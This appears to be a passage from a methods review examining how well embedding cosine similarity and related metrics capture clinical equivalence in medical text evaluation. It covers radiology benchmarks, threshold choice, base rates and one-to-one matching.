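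Tests like this may measure sensitivity to wording rather than blindness to negation, because negating a sentence usually adds a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by writing both faithful and unfaithful versions of each sentence, some close to the original wording and some far from it. Frias measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

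When Frias compared closely worded reversals with loosely worded paraphrases, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. When reversals and paraphrases shared about the same number of words with the original, the two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so they evidently represent reversals to some extent. The evidence is limited because each comparison used only ten pairs per category and one person labelled all the pairs.

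*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) points to a similar conclusion for encoders that handle both images and text. Adding "not" moved a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the vector's length. But cosine similarity barely reflects a shift of that size. If both vectors have length one and lie 0.31 apart, their cosine is

1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95

Even if an encoder is sensitive to the word "not", the distances between its embeddings may not match differences in clinical meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how far BioClinicalBERT's embeddings of medical questions moved when the questions were rephrased without changing their clinical meaning. Paraphrases that involved negation moved the embeddings farthest. So an encoder can place contradictory texts too close together and equivalent ones too far apart.

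Changes in dose or certainty may be even harder to detect than negation. Frias also audited a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The program flagged a rewrite when the cosine fell below 0.60, and it caught none of 56 such changes. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Using cosine to separate changed instructions from faithful ones gave an AUROC of about 0.44 for negations, but at most 0.16 for altered quantities and 0.125 for "must" weakened to "should". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested a range of embedding models on numerical details and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The models also treated 8% and 0.08 as different.

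Older metrics also have trouble detecting omissions. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) deleted every mention of a dose or a side of the body from clinical notes, and ROUGE scores hardly changed because nearly all the other words remained.

### An encoder that passes

One encoder passes most of these tests, at least on short phrases. *QureRadEmbed* trained a general encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on over a million radiology reports and on artificial phrases that differed in one or two details. Before this training, the encoder did little better than guessing on size (52% correct) and only somewhat better on side (66%).

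They then tested ten attributes, including side, severity, size, certainty and change over time. Each test item had an anchor phrase, a reworded phrase that agreed with it on the attribute, and one that didn't. The trained encoder placed the agreeing phrase closer to the anchor in 99.6% of items. It also learned degrees of severity. "Trace" had a cosine of 0.51 with "mild", 0.26 with "moderate" and 0.11 with "severe". The same procedure had generated the training and test phrases, which makes the test easier, but the encoder still got 96.5% right on a separate set with independent wording.

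Success on phrases did not carry over to whole reports. The researchers changed one sentence in a real report to introduce an error, and asked a language model to paraphrase the original report without changing its meaning. The encoder should score the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the report with the error. When the error swapped left and right, the encoder did so in only 9.7% of comparisons on X-ray reports and 7.4% on CT reports.

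A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a report has ten sentences whose vectors have length one and are all at right angles to each other, and the report's embedding is their average. If an error replaces one sentence's vector with a new one at right angles to all ten, the cosine between the two reports is 0.90. If a paraphrase instead shifts every sentence a little, so that each has a cosine of 0.88 with its original, the cosine between the reports is also 0.88. The report with the error scores higher than the paraphrase, even though the wrong sentence's vector has a cosine of 0 with the original's. The real encoder doesn't average sentence vectors, but it also has to fit the whole report into a single vector.

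The encoder did much better when the harmless alternative replaced only a few words with synonyms. In that test, it scored the erroneous report lower than the harmless one in 91% of comparisons, and in 99.8% when the error was an omission. Whether the encoder passes such a test therefore depends on how much correct reports vary in wording.

Language models can also misjudge how similar two texts are. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) asked language models to rate pairs of reports that differed by a small negation, and even the best model, LLaMA 3.1, tended to rate the pairs as too similar.

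### Why a cosine is not an equivalence

These failures might only show that current encoders are not good enough. But there is a more general argument that no cosine threshold can amount to clinical equivalence. It relies on three differences between the two.

Clinical equivalence is transitive, meaning that if reports A and B support the same decisions, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. A cosine threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the embeddings of A, B and C are vectors at 0, 25 and 50 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.906, but A and C have a cosine of 0.643. With a threshold of 0.9, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. In general, two texts that both match a reference at a threshold t can have a cosine with each other as low as 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 when t is 0.9.

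Clinical equivalence as defined here is transitive because it requires the same decisions. If a clinic rescans every nodule of 6 mm or more, nodules of 5 mm and 6 mm are not equivalent, however close they are. Clinicians' judgements aren't transitive if "equivalent" only means "close enough that nobody would object". A radiologist may treat nodules of 5 mm and 6 mm as the same, and likewise 6 mm and 7 mm, but not 5 mm and 7 mm.

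An encoder could give all equivalent texts the same direction and keep the similarity between non-equivalent texts below the threshold, which would make matching transitive. This part of the argument therefore applies only to encoders whose vectors vary with wording, which include every encoder tested above. It also matters little when each generated text is compared with just one reference, because no chain of matches arises.

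Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the two texts doesn't change the score. If one report describes a pneumothorax and the other doesn't, the score is the same whether the model missed the pneumothorax or invented it. But a patient whose pneumothorax is missed may go home untreated, while a patient with an invented one may need only an extra X-ray.

Clinical equivalence is symmetric, like cosine similarity. If A supports the same decisions as B, then B supports the same decisions as A. Symmetry therefore prevents cosine from measuring how harmful a difference is, but doesn't rule it out as a test of equivalence. This limitation matters whenever researchers use cosine to rank imperfect reports.

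QureRadEmbed tried an asymmetric score built from cosines between individual sentences. Every generated sentence needs a close match in the reference, but only the reference's abnormal sentences need one in the generated report. This raised the success rate on switched sides from 9.7% to 45.2% for X-rays and from 7.4% to 63.0% for CT. The drawback is that a report can omit normal findings without penalty, even though "no pneumothorax" is sometimes what the doctor needs to know.

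Whether two reports are clinically equivalent depends on the decision being made. If a clinic rescans nodules of 6 mm or more, a report of a 5 mm nodule and a report of a 7 mm nodule lead to different decisions about a follow-up scan, but the difference is irrelevant to a doctor deciding whether to drain a pneumothorax. The cosine similarity between the two reports' embeddings is the same for both decisions.

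Better training on sizes doesn't remove this problem. For sizes a and b, the QureRadEmbed team used the target score

1 − 2|a − b| / max(a, b)

This gives 0.43 for 5 mm and 7 mm, and 0 for 7 mm and 14 mm. Yet the clinic would rescan the 7 mm and 14 mm nodules but not the 5 mm one.

A natural response is to make the score depend on the decision. The same team trained eleven small add-ons that each convert the encoder's vectors into a cosine for one attribute, such as side or size. The resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the intended ones. Cao similarly gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, but only for tasks where negation matters. These methods weaken the objection considerably, but someone still has to specify which attributes matter for each decision and where the cut-offs lie, and that specification contains most of the clinical judgement.

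The best objection to this argument is that a proxy can be useful without being identical to its target. Doctors are right to use thermometers, even though a thermometer doesn't measure infection. Likewise, a cosine could be useful if it tends to be higher for equivalent reports, even if it is neither transitive nor sensitive to the decision. The three differences alone therefore can't settle whether to use the score.

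But how well a proxy works depends on which texts it has to tell apart. Suppose someone compares a reference with 100 reports. Fifty are unrelated and score 0.30, 25 are correct paraphrases and score 0.88, and 25 name the wrong side of the body and score 0.90. Across all 100, the correlation between score and equivalence is 0.56, even though every report with the wrong side scores higher than every correct paraphrase. The correlation comes entirely from the unrelated reports, which nobody would confuse with the reference.

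Clinical equivalence isn't always the goal. In *Synthetic4Health*, Ren, Belkadi and colleagues (2025) generated artificial clinical letters for research and teaching, and recommended BERTScore as the main metric. The letters had to preserve clinical information while differing from the originals. Because no one would treat a patient based on them, naming the wrong side in a letter would be a flaw but wouldn't lead to surgery on the wrong lung.

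## How embedding scores compare with clinicians' judgements

Researchers test whether a similarity score reflects clinical quality by comparing it with clinicians' judgements of the same texts. How well the two agree depends heavily on what the clinicians rate and how much the texts differ from each other.

### Checking a score against experts

In some studies, experts judge how similar two texts are in meaning. In others, they count the errors in a generated text, often separating significant errors, which would change the patient's care, from minor ones. In *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave an overall rating from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference).

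The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of reports and checks whether the metric gives the higher score to the report with fewer errors. If it does so in C pairs and does the opposite in D pairs, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose a radiologist finds 0, 1, 2 and 5 errors in four reports, and a metric scores them 0.95, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.70. The metric ranks five of the six pairs of reports correctly and reverses the second and third reports, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 0 means that the metric ranks half the pairs correctly, as expected by chance, and a τ of 0.5 means that it ranks three quarters correctly. The radiology studies below use a variant, τ-b, that adjusts for ties.

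Radiologists don't fully agree with each other either. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of CT reports, each read by two radiologists. The τ between the two radiologists was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors, so they agreed more on which errors existed than on which were significant. A metric can agree with the radiologists better than they agree with each other, because each radiologist's count includes personal quirks and a consistent metric adds none of its own.

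A τ calculated over a whole benchmark barely measures how a metric ranks two reports on the same patient. *RadEval*, a 2025 benchmark, has 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 references. They form 194,376 pairs, but only 624 of those (0.3%) share a reference. If a metric went from ranking all 624 of these pairs correctly to ranking them all incorrectly, its τ would fall by less than 0.01. GRPO compares only drafts written for the same X-ray, so the other 99.7% of pairs are irrelevant to it.

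### Ratings of similarity

Embeddings do well when experts rate similarity itself. BioBERT, for example, reached a correlation of 0.762 on BIOSSES, though this isn't directly comparable with the τ values below because the texts and ratings are different. But two sentences can get a fairly high similarity rating even when they disagree about which side a pneumothorax is on, which a radiologist would count as a significant error. Doing well on BIOSSES is therefore good evidence that an encoder can find related sentences, but much weaker evidence that it can grade a report.

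### Radiologists' error counts

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) created ReXVal, an early benchmark for comparing metrics with radiologists' judgements. It has 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with four real reports from the same collection's training set. Each of the four was the best match on a different metric. Six radiologists counted the errors each matched report would contain if it described the reference report's patient.

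The newer benchmarks use reports written by models:

- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, had radiologists annotate the 624 reports described above, which came from three chest X-ray models.
- RadPref, which Baharoon and colleagues released, has 100 references with two reports each. Three chest radiologists rated all of them and marked the errors.
- The CT benchmark from Corbière and colleagues has 100 references with three reports each. A language model rewrote each reference three times in a single style and inserted between zero and seven errors. Two out of a panel of four radiologists read each version without knowing which errors it contained.

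The table shows each metric's τ with the radiologists' error counts, as Corbière and colleagues compiled them. GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch all use a language model to compare the two reports and identify errors.

| Metric | ReXVal (all errors) | RadEval (significant errors) | RadPref (significant errors) | CT benchmark (significant errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
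| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

BERTScore ranks about three quarters of pairs correctly on ReXVal, which seems reasonable, but its results on RadEval and the CT benchmark are hard to distinguish from chance. It scores slightly below ROUGE on all four benchmarks. The gaps are small enough to be noise, but there is no evidence here that matching words by their embeddings improves on counting shared words.

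The drop is most likely because the newer reports are harder to tell apart. ReXVal's reports describe other patients, so some of them are very wrong. On the CT benchmark, the three versions of a report have the same style and similar lengths, and differ only in content. BERTScore's τ there is still only 0.05 when all errors are counted instead of just significant ones. RadPref falls in between, perhaps because its two reports per reference come from very different sources, the medical model MedGemma and a GPT model.

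BERTScore compares texts piece by piece, so these results are only indirect evidence about the cosine between whole reports. The best-known whole-report cosine in radiology compares two reports' CheXbert embeddings, which come from the network behind the CheXbert labels. The table has no separate row for it, but RadCliQ combines it with BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1, weighting the four to predict radiologists' error counts. RadCliQ does better than BERTScore on three of the four benchmarks, but it also falls from 0.61 on ReXVal to 0.11 on RadEval. Its 0.04 on the CT benchmark is less informative, because CheXbert's labels are for chest X-rays and half of those scans are of the abdomen.

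A better encoder doesn't seem to help much. Xu and colleagues trained one on radiology reports and tested how well it found reports with the same diagnosis. On average, 60% of its top five results were correct, compared with 47% for BERT. But the score they built on it correlated only weakly with significant errors (τ = 0.076, compared with 0.027 for ordinary BERTScore).

BERTScore's τ also varied by type of error. It was 0.25 for badly written reports but only 0.05 for false findings, which was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting bad writing than false findings. SRR-BERT, a program that assigns 55 diagnostic labels, had a τ of 0.51 for missing findings.

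The evidence is less clear on how well metrics rank reports on the same X-ray. Xu and colleagues report that BERTScore's τ rises to 0.16 when the analysis is done by study, but Corbière and colleagues got 0.06 when they repeated it. According to Corbière and colleagues, the benchmark's scripts drop studies where a metric scores all three reports the same and pool the rest, so even this analysis may compare reports on different patients. When they compared only reports from the same study, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. Part of the larger lead therefore reflected differences in how many errors X-rays lead to, which don't help in choosing between two drafts for the same X-ray.

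Baharoon and colleagues used RadJudge, a set of 30 cases, to test whether metrics rank reports as radiologists do. In each case, three radiologists had agreed on how to rank several reports against one reference. BERTScore matched their ranking in 6 cases, GREEN in 10 and CRIMSON in all 30. BERTScore was right in all three cases about diagnostic precision, but wrong in all three about location errors and all three about paraphrases.

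The test probably exaggerates the differences. CRIMSON's designers also put together the cases, some of which illustrate its design principles. When the radiologists considered two reports equally good, a metric passed only if its scores for them were within 0.01 of each other. BERTScore changes whenever the wording does, so it would rarely meet that condition.

Metrics that use language models agree with radiologists much better than embedding scores do. RadMatch splits both reports into findings, matches them and grades each difference. Asking the same model to count the significant errors worked about as well, with a τ of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEval, so the advantage over embeddings seems to come from a capable model reading the two reports side by side. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) also found that a simple request for a score had the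 best average correlation with experts, but that the judges often miscounted errors, especially when several findings were missing. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reports that language models readily detect real errors but also tend to penalise harmless variations.

### Similarity scores next to clinical ratings

Outside radiology, few studies report both an embedding score and a clinical rating for the same output. In three that do, the two measures disagree in different ways.

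Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, put 20 questions about managing hepatitis C to GPT-4 Turbo. They started with the model alone and then improved how it received the treatment guidelines, one step at a time. Experts graded each answer as accurate or not, and an embedding score measured its similarity to an expert's answer.

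| Set-up | Accurate answers | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 43% | 0.939 |
| Guidelines added | 67% | 0.954 |
| Text cleaned, tables converted to data files | 78% | 0.956 |
| Consistent structure, tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 0.956 |
| Custom instructions added | 99% | 0.957 |
| 54 example answers added | 99% | 0.958 |

Kresevic and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy and similarity among the set-ups that included guidelines. This may slightly understate how well the embedding score tracks accuracy, since its average never falls as accuracy rises. METEOR, a word-overlap score, fell from 0.429 to 0.408 while accuracy rose from 78% to 90%. But most of the embedding score's increases in the table are smaller than the uncertainty in its averages, which is at least 0.0016, given roughly 100 answers per set-up and a standard deviation of about 0.016 between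 answers within each set-up.

Most of the increase in the score also came in the first step, when the model was first given the guidelines. That step raised accuracy by 24 points and the score by 0.015. The remaining steps raised accuracy by another 32 points but the score by only 0.004. A model given the guidelines probably uses more of their vocabulary, as the experts would have done, and this could make its answers more similar to the experts' answers even when its answers are wrong.

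The score is even less useful for judging single answers. If the scores in each set-up follow a bell curve, a random answer from the last set-up has about a 79% chance of outscoring a random answer from the model alone. Its chance of outscoring a random answer from the second set-up, where a third of the answers are wrong, is only about 57%.

*Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that are hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as high. Nurses and the language model Mistral each extracted four kinds of information from 100 goals-of-care notes, which record conversations about what treatment seriously ill patients want. The average cosine similarity between BioBERT embeddings of the nurses' and Mistral's extractions was 0.814 for code status (such as whether to attempt resuscitation),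 0.781 for completed documents, 0.770 for the patient's priorities and 0.609 for who should make decisions if the patient can't.

Ekbote and colleagues describe the first three scores as high similarity, but 0.770 may not mean much, because BioBERT gave texts from entirely different domains an average cosine of 0.756 in *Correlation Is Not Enough*. The lower score for decision makers is also hard to interpret. The model may have named the wrong person, as the researchers suggest, but the answers are likely to be short, and "wife" and a woman's name could have dissimilar embeddings even when they refer to the same person.

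A hospital physician then rated both sets of extractions for 20 of the notes, without knowing which were the nurses'. The model's extractions averaged 3 out of 5 and the nurses' averaged 4. Cosine similarity could not have shown that the nurses did better, because it is symmetric. A model that copied the nurses' extractions exactly would have had a cosine of 1 but a physician rating of only about 4. The study doesn't report whether notes with higher cosines also got higher ratings.

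Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, found a clearer disagreement between embedding scores and clinicians' ratings. They had six language models translate 20 hospital discharge letters from French to English. They then used three encoders that handle both languages to compute the cosine similarity between each letter and its translation, and four clinicians rated the translations on accuracy, completeness, safety and other qualities.

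| Model | Overall rank by cosine | Clinicians' ratings | Translations with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 1 | about neutral | 2 of 20 |
| Falcon3 | 2 | satisfied or better | 1 of 20 |
| Mistral-small | 3 | satisfied or better | 0 of 20 |
| Meditron3 | 4 | about neutral | 2 of 20 |
| Llama3.1 | 5 | satisfied or better | 1 of 20 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 6 | dissatisfied | 11 of 20 |

All three encoders ranked Phi4 first, while the clinicians preferred three other models, including one the encoders ranked near the bottom. Xu and colleagues had chosen separately trained encoders to reduce the risk of shared biases. The encoders still agreed closely with each other, which shows that agreement between encoders isn't evidence of agreement with clinicians.

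The encoders did identify the worst model, Meditron3-Phi4. It cut off its output at about 1,000 tokens, so long letters lost their endings, and a large omission like this evidently lowers the cosine. The τ between the cosine ranking and the number of translations without invented content is 0.21 across all six models, but −0.22 without Meditron3-Phi4. Neither figure is reliable, because a difference of one or two letters out of 20 could easily be chance, but they show how a single obvious failure can make a negative correlation positive.

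The clinicians' ratings have weaknesses too. Each clinician rated different letters, so a strict clinician or a difficult letter could have affected the averages, although every model translated the same 20 letters. The clinicians also disagreed most about Phi4's readability.

Comparing a translation with its source also rewards copying. If a model returned the French letter unchanged, the cosine would be exactly 1, higher than for any real translation. Anyone reading the output would see that it hadn't been translated, but a model trained on this score could learn to copy the source. Xu and colleagues avoided cosine similarity for grading summaries, partly because it doesn't penalise copying.

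### Averaging in similarity to the question

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, used a score with a similar weakness. They tested language models on Med-HALT, a benchmark designed to provoke false medical statements. An encoder called UMLSBERT produced embeddings of the question, the correct answer and the model's output, and the score was the average of two cosines:

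combined score = (answer similarity + question similarity) / 2

The second term measures whether the output is relevant to the question, which could help identify rambling or off-topic answers. But the output most similar to a question is the question itself, and a model that repeats it gets the same combined score as one that gives the correct answer word for word. If the cosine between the question and the correct answer is s, the correct answer has an answer similarity of 1 and a question similarity of s, while the repeated question has an answer similarity of s and a question similarity of 1. Both have a combined score of (1 + s)/2, which is 0.75 if s is 0.5.

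An output scores highest when its embedding lies halfway between those of the question and the answer. This maximum score is √((1 + s)/2), where s is the cosine similarity between the question and answer embeddings, or about 0.87 when s is 0.5. The formula therefore favours an output that restates the question before answering it over one that only gives the answer, even though the restatement adds no medical information.

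Restating the question can also give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. Suppose the correct drug and a wrong one have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the question. If a model restates the question and names the wrong drug, its output might lie halfway between the question and the wrong drug, with a cosine of 0.87 to the question and 0.75 to the correct drug. Its combined score, the average of the two cosines, is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for naming the correct drug alone. These numbers are invented, and a real encoder won't place the combined text exactly halfway, but any encoder that reflects the whole text will tend to have this problem.

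The first term, answer similarity, is also questionable for one of Med-HALT's tests, in which none of the medical options is right and the model has to choose "None of the above". If the encoder compares the output with that phrase, a model that explains why each option is wrong may get a low answer similarity because its explanation is full of medical terms.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless report a strong correlation between this score and resistance to hallucination. The best general models had similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9, while older models trained on medical text had scores of 0.1 to 0.4 and hallucinated much more often. But these models differ greatly in ability, and a weak model's output may be off-topic as well as false, which either similarity would detect. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the score can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when both are fluent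 and on topic. Reporting the two similarities separately would at least let readers see when repeating the question raised a model's score.

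## Turning a score into a match

A cosine gives a degree of similarity, but many evaluations need a yes or no. If doctors have listed two problems in an intensive-care patient and a model has listed five, researchers want to know how many of the doctors' problems the model found. The usual method is to choose a threshold τ and count two texts as a match if their cosine reaches it:

match(x, y) = 1 if cos(x, y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

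With the cut-off τ at 0.5, pairs scoring 0.51 and 0.99 count equally, and a pair scoring 0.49 does not count. Some training rewards instead use a margin, which preserves the differences between scores above the cut-off.

The rule can accept a pair that an expert would reject (a spurious match) or reject a pair that an expert would accept. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true matches, and recall is the share of true matches that the rule accepts. Raising the threshold cannot increase recall. It usually increases precision, but not if spurious matches score higher than true ones.

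### A threshold that works

The best evidence for thresholds in medicine comes from *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which divided the records of 94 intensive-care stays into half-hour windows. Senior doctors who could see the whole stay labelled 930 of them with the patient's acute problems, the actions likely to help, and actions to avoid ("red flags"). For each labelled window, a language model received only the record up to that point and listed up to five problems and five actions in its own words. *RealICU* then used PubMedBERT embeddings to match the model's lists with the doctors'.

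The threshold was chosen using 100 pairs of actions labeled by one intensive-care specialist, 50 that matched and 50 that didn't. The AUROC was 0.996, so a random true match almost always scored higher than a random non-match. The table shows the results at each threshold, with counts calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Threshold | True matches accepted (of 50) | Non-matches accepted (of 50) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
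|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 14 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5, which had the highest F1. This result is much better than those for embedding scores on whole radiology reports, probably in part because each vector represents a single short action rather than many findings.

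Raising the threshold would make the models look both less useful and less dangerous, so a high threshold isn't necessarily a cautious choice. At 0.7, the rule already rejects 34 of the 50 true matches, and a researcher who chose 0.8 because it sounded strict would conclude that the models got almost nothing right. The same rule decides whether a recommended action matches a red flag, so a higher threshold would also count fewer dangerous recommendations.

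### What fifty non-matches can show

At 0.5, the rule accepted none of the 50 non-matches, which rules out false-match rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of seeing no false match in 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. A rate of 2% or 3% would also fit the result well. The rule accepted 46 of the 50 true matches, which is compatible with a true recall of about 81% to 97%.

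Shen and colleagues used the same 100 pairs to choose the threshold and to measure how well it worked, which makes the result look slightly too good. The rule made five errors at 0.4 and four at 0.5, so a difference of one error decided between them. The bias is probably small, because they compared only seven thresholds and the scores separated the two groups well.

The difficulty of the non-matches matters more. Cosine similarity can easily separate "start antibiotics" from "check potassium", but not "start furosemide" from "stop furosemide". The researchers don't explain how they selected the non-matches, but 36 of the 50 scored below 0.3, so most probably had little in common. The pairs also included only actions, although the benchmark uses the same threshold for medical problems.

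One patient described in the paper illustrates a harder comparison. The patient had a heart defect that kept blood oxygen between 85% and 93%, and the doctors' red flag was giving oxygen to raise it above 95%. The model recommended continuing oxygen with a target of 88–92% and avoiding too much of it. The benchmark counted this as a red flag. There is some basis for that, since the doctors wanted oxygen given only below 85% or if the patient had symptoms, but the model's target was well below the 95% they had warned about.

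The other patient had a brain haemorrhage. The model advised using norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to maintain blood flow to the brain, and the benchmark counted this as a match with the doctors' recommendations. The recommendations printed with the case are temperature management and monitoring the patient's respiratory secretions. The nursing record for that half hour does mention drugs that raise blood pressure, so the printed list may be incomplete. Shen and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate the model's mistakes, so the cases can't show how often the matching goes wrong.

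### When true matches are rare

Precision depends on how many of the compared pairs are true matches, which is the base rate. If π is the base rate, r is recall and q is the share of non-matches that the rule accepts, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

The researchers designed the calibration set so that half the pairs were matches. In the benchmark, the doctors listed about 2.2 problems per window. Comparing five suggestions with two problems produces ten pairs, and usually no more than two of them can be true matches. If the model is mostly wrong, the share of true matches is much lower.

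The table shows how precision changes with the base rate. The middle column uses the recall (100%) and false-match rate (10%) measured at a threshold of 0.4. The last column uses the recall measured at 0.5 and assumes a false-match rate of 6%, the highest the data allow.

| Share of pairs that truly match | Precision at 0.4 | Precision at 0.5, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
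| 10% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.17 | 0.24 |

With the same encoder and a threshold of 0.4, the share of accepted pairs that are wrong rises from 9% in the first row to 47% in the third. A threshold chosen for its F1 on a balanced set therefore tends to be too low when true matches are rare.

### The best of many comparisons

Evaluations often count a generated item as correct if it matches anything on the reference list. Choi, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *VSPO*, write this rule out for a model that generates questions for checking formal descriptions of a field's concepts. A generated question is valid if

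max cos(generated question, reference question) ≥ 0.7

where the maximum runs over all the reference questions. Every additional reference is another chance to reach the threshold. If each comparison with an unrelated item has a probability q of producing a spurious match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one in m comparisons is

1 − (1 − q)^m

For ten comparisons at the 6% limit from RealICU, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. A model that got everything wrong could therefore appear to find at least one of the patient's problems in almost half the windows.

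RealICU's results suggest that the true false-match rate is below 46%. In the weakest set-up, a language model that saw only the current half hour found at least one acute problem in 21% of windows. If it made ten comparisons per window and every success was spurious, the false-match rate would be about 2.4% per comparison. The 46% is therefore a limit on what the calibration set can rule out, not an estimate of the true rate. But with ten comparisons per window, even a 1% false-match rate would give a spurious success in about one window in ten.

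Taking the maximum also makes precision depend on the length of the reference list. When Choi and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's questions with a list aimed at errors they had introduced, 49.0% counted as valid. With a larger list that added more general questions, 82.1% did. Much of the increase may be legitimate, since the general questions were also acceptable and this test included additional cases. But adding references can raise this precision and never lower it, whether or not the new matches are real.

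A threshold can also exaggerate small differences in similarity. Choi and colleagues tested a small Llama model on three types of introduced error. The average best cosine hardly varied, at 0.601, 0.588 and 0.588, but the share of valid questions was 31.6%, 21.6% and 37.9%. Many of the cosines were probably close to the 0.7 threshold, where a tiny change turns a failure into a success. Choi and colleagues therefore also report the average cosine.

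One-to-one matching limits some of these problems by using each item only once. Suppose the doctors list septic shock and kidney failure, and the model lists septic shock, sepsis, severe infection, fever and anaemia. If the model's first three suggestions all reach the threshold with the doctors' "septic shock", best-of-many matching gives a precision of 3/5. One-to-one matching gives 1/5, because the doctors' item can match only one suggestion. It also prevents a vague suggestion such as "multiple organ failure" from matching both of the doctors' problems.

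*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's comments on student essays with an instructor's by matching them one-to-one. It used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the model's comment A scores 0.8 with the instructor's first comment and 0.7 with the second, while comment B scores 0.6 and 0.2. Starting with the most similar pair would match A with the first comment and leave B with the second, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm matches A with the second and B with the first, for a total of 1.3.

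Their scoring doesn't need a threshold. A language model rates each pair of comments from 0 to 4, and the total for the best pairing is divided by the highest total possible for each list. If a model writes five comments, the instructor writes two, and the best pairs are rated 4 and 2, then

precision = 6 / (5 × 4) = 0.30

recall = 6 / (2 × 4) = 0.75

Five more irrelevant comments would halve precision and leave recall unchanged. Across 74 set-ups, the number of comments correlated with precision at −0.85, and the extra comments raised recall only modestly. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used a language model for the ratings because it correlated better with human ratings (0.81) than the best embedding method did (about 0.67).

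One-to-one matching only limits how much credit a model can get from repetition, vague answers and long lists; it doesn't make an individual comparison more reliable. If all ten comparisons involve unrelated items, the chance of at least one spurious match is the same as it would be without one-to-one matching.

### Moving a threshold to another encoder

Encoders produce cosines in different ranges, so a threshold of 0.5 is stricter with some than with others. Shen and colleagues used a version of PubMedBERT that had been fine-tuned to produce embeddings. The original PubMedBERT gives even unrelated texts a cosine of about 0.9, so almost any pair would pass a threshold of 0.5.

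In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) needed a much higher threshold for one of Google's Gemini encoders. They had language models extract hypotheses from social-science papers and rated each extraction against the hypothesis an expert had marked. They tried every threshold from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. The best was 0.89, with an F1 of 0.72, so at least one of precision and recall was 0.72 or lower.

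This F1 is far below RealICU's 0.96, but this doesn't show the Gemini encoder is worse. Koneru and colleagues calibrated on real model outputs, which were often on the right topic but stated the wrong hypothesis. Their F1 is probably closer to what a threshold achieves when most candidates are plausible.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used a cosine threshold of 0.825 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B to filter out bad paraphrases of short questions about images, after a language model had judged each paraphrase. On 310 pairs labelled by people, the filter and a check on punctuation and capital letters together raised the best set-up's precision from 0.530 to 0.671 but lowered its recall from 0.946 to 0.847. It is unclear how much of the gain in precision came from the threshold, and about a third of the accepted paraphrases were still invalid. Still, cosine similarity is a reasonable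 way to remove texts that have drifted far from the original, since this doesn't require detecting a changed detail.

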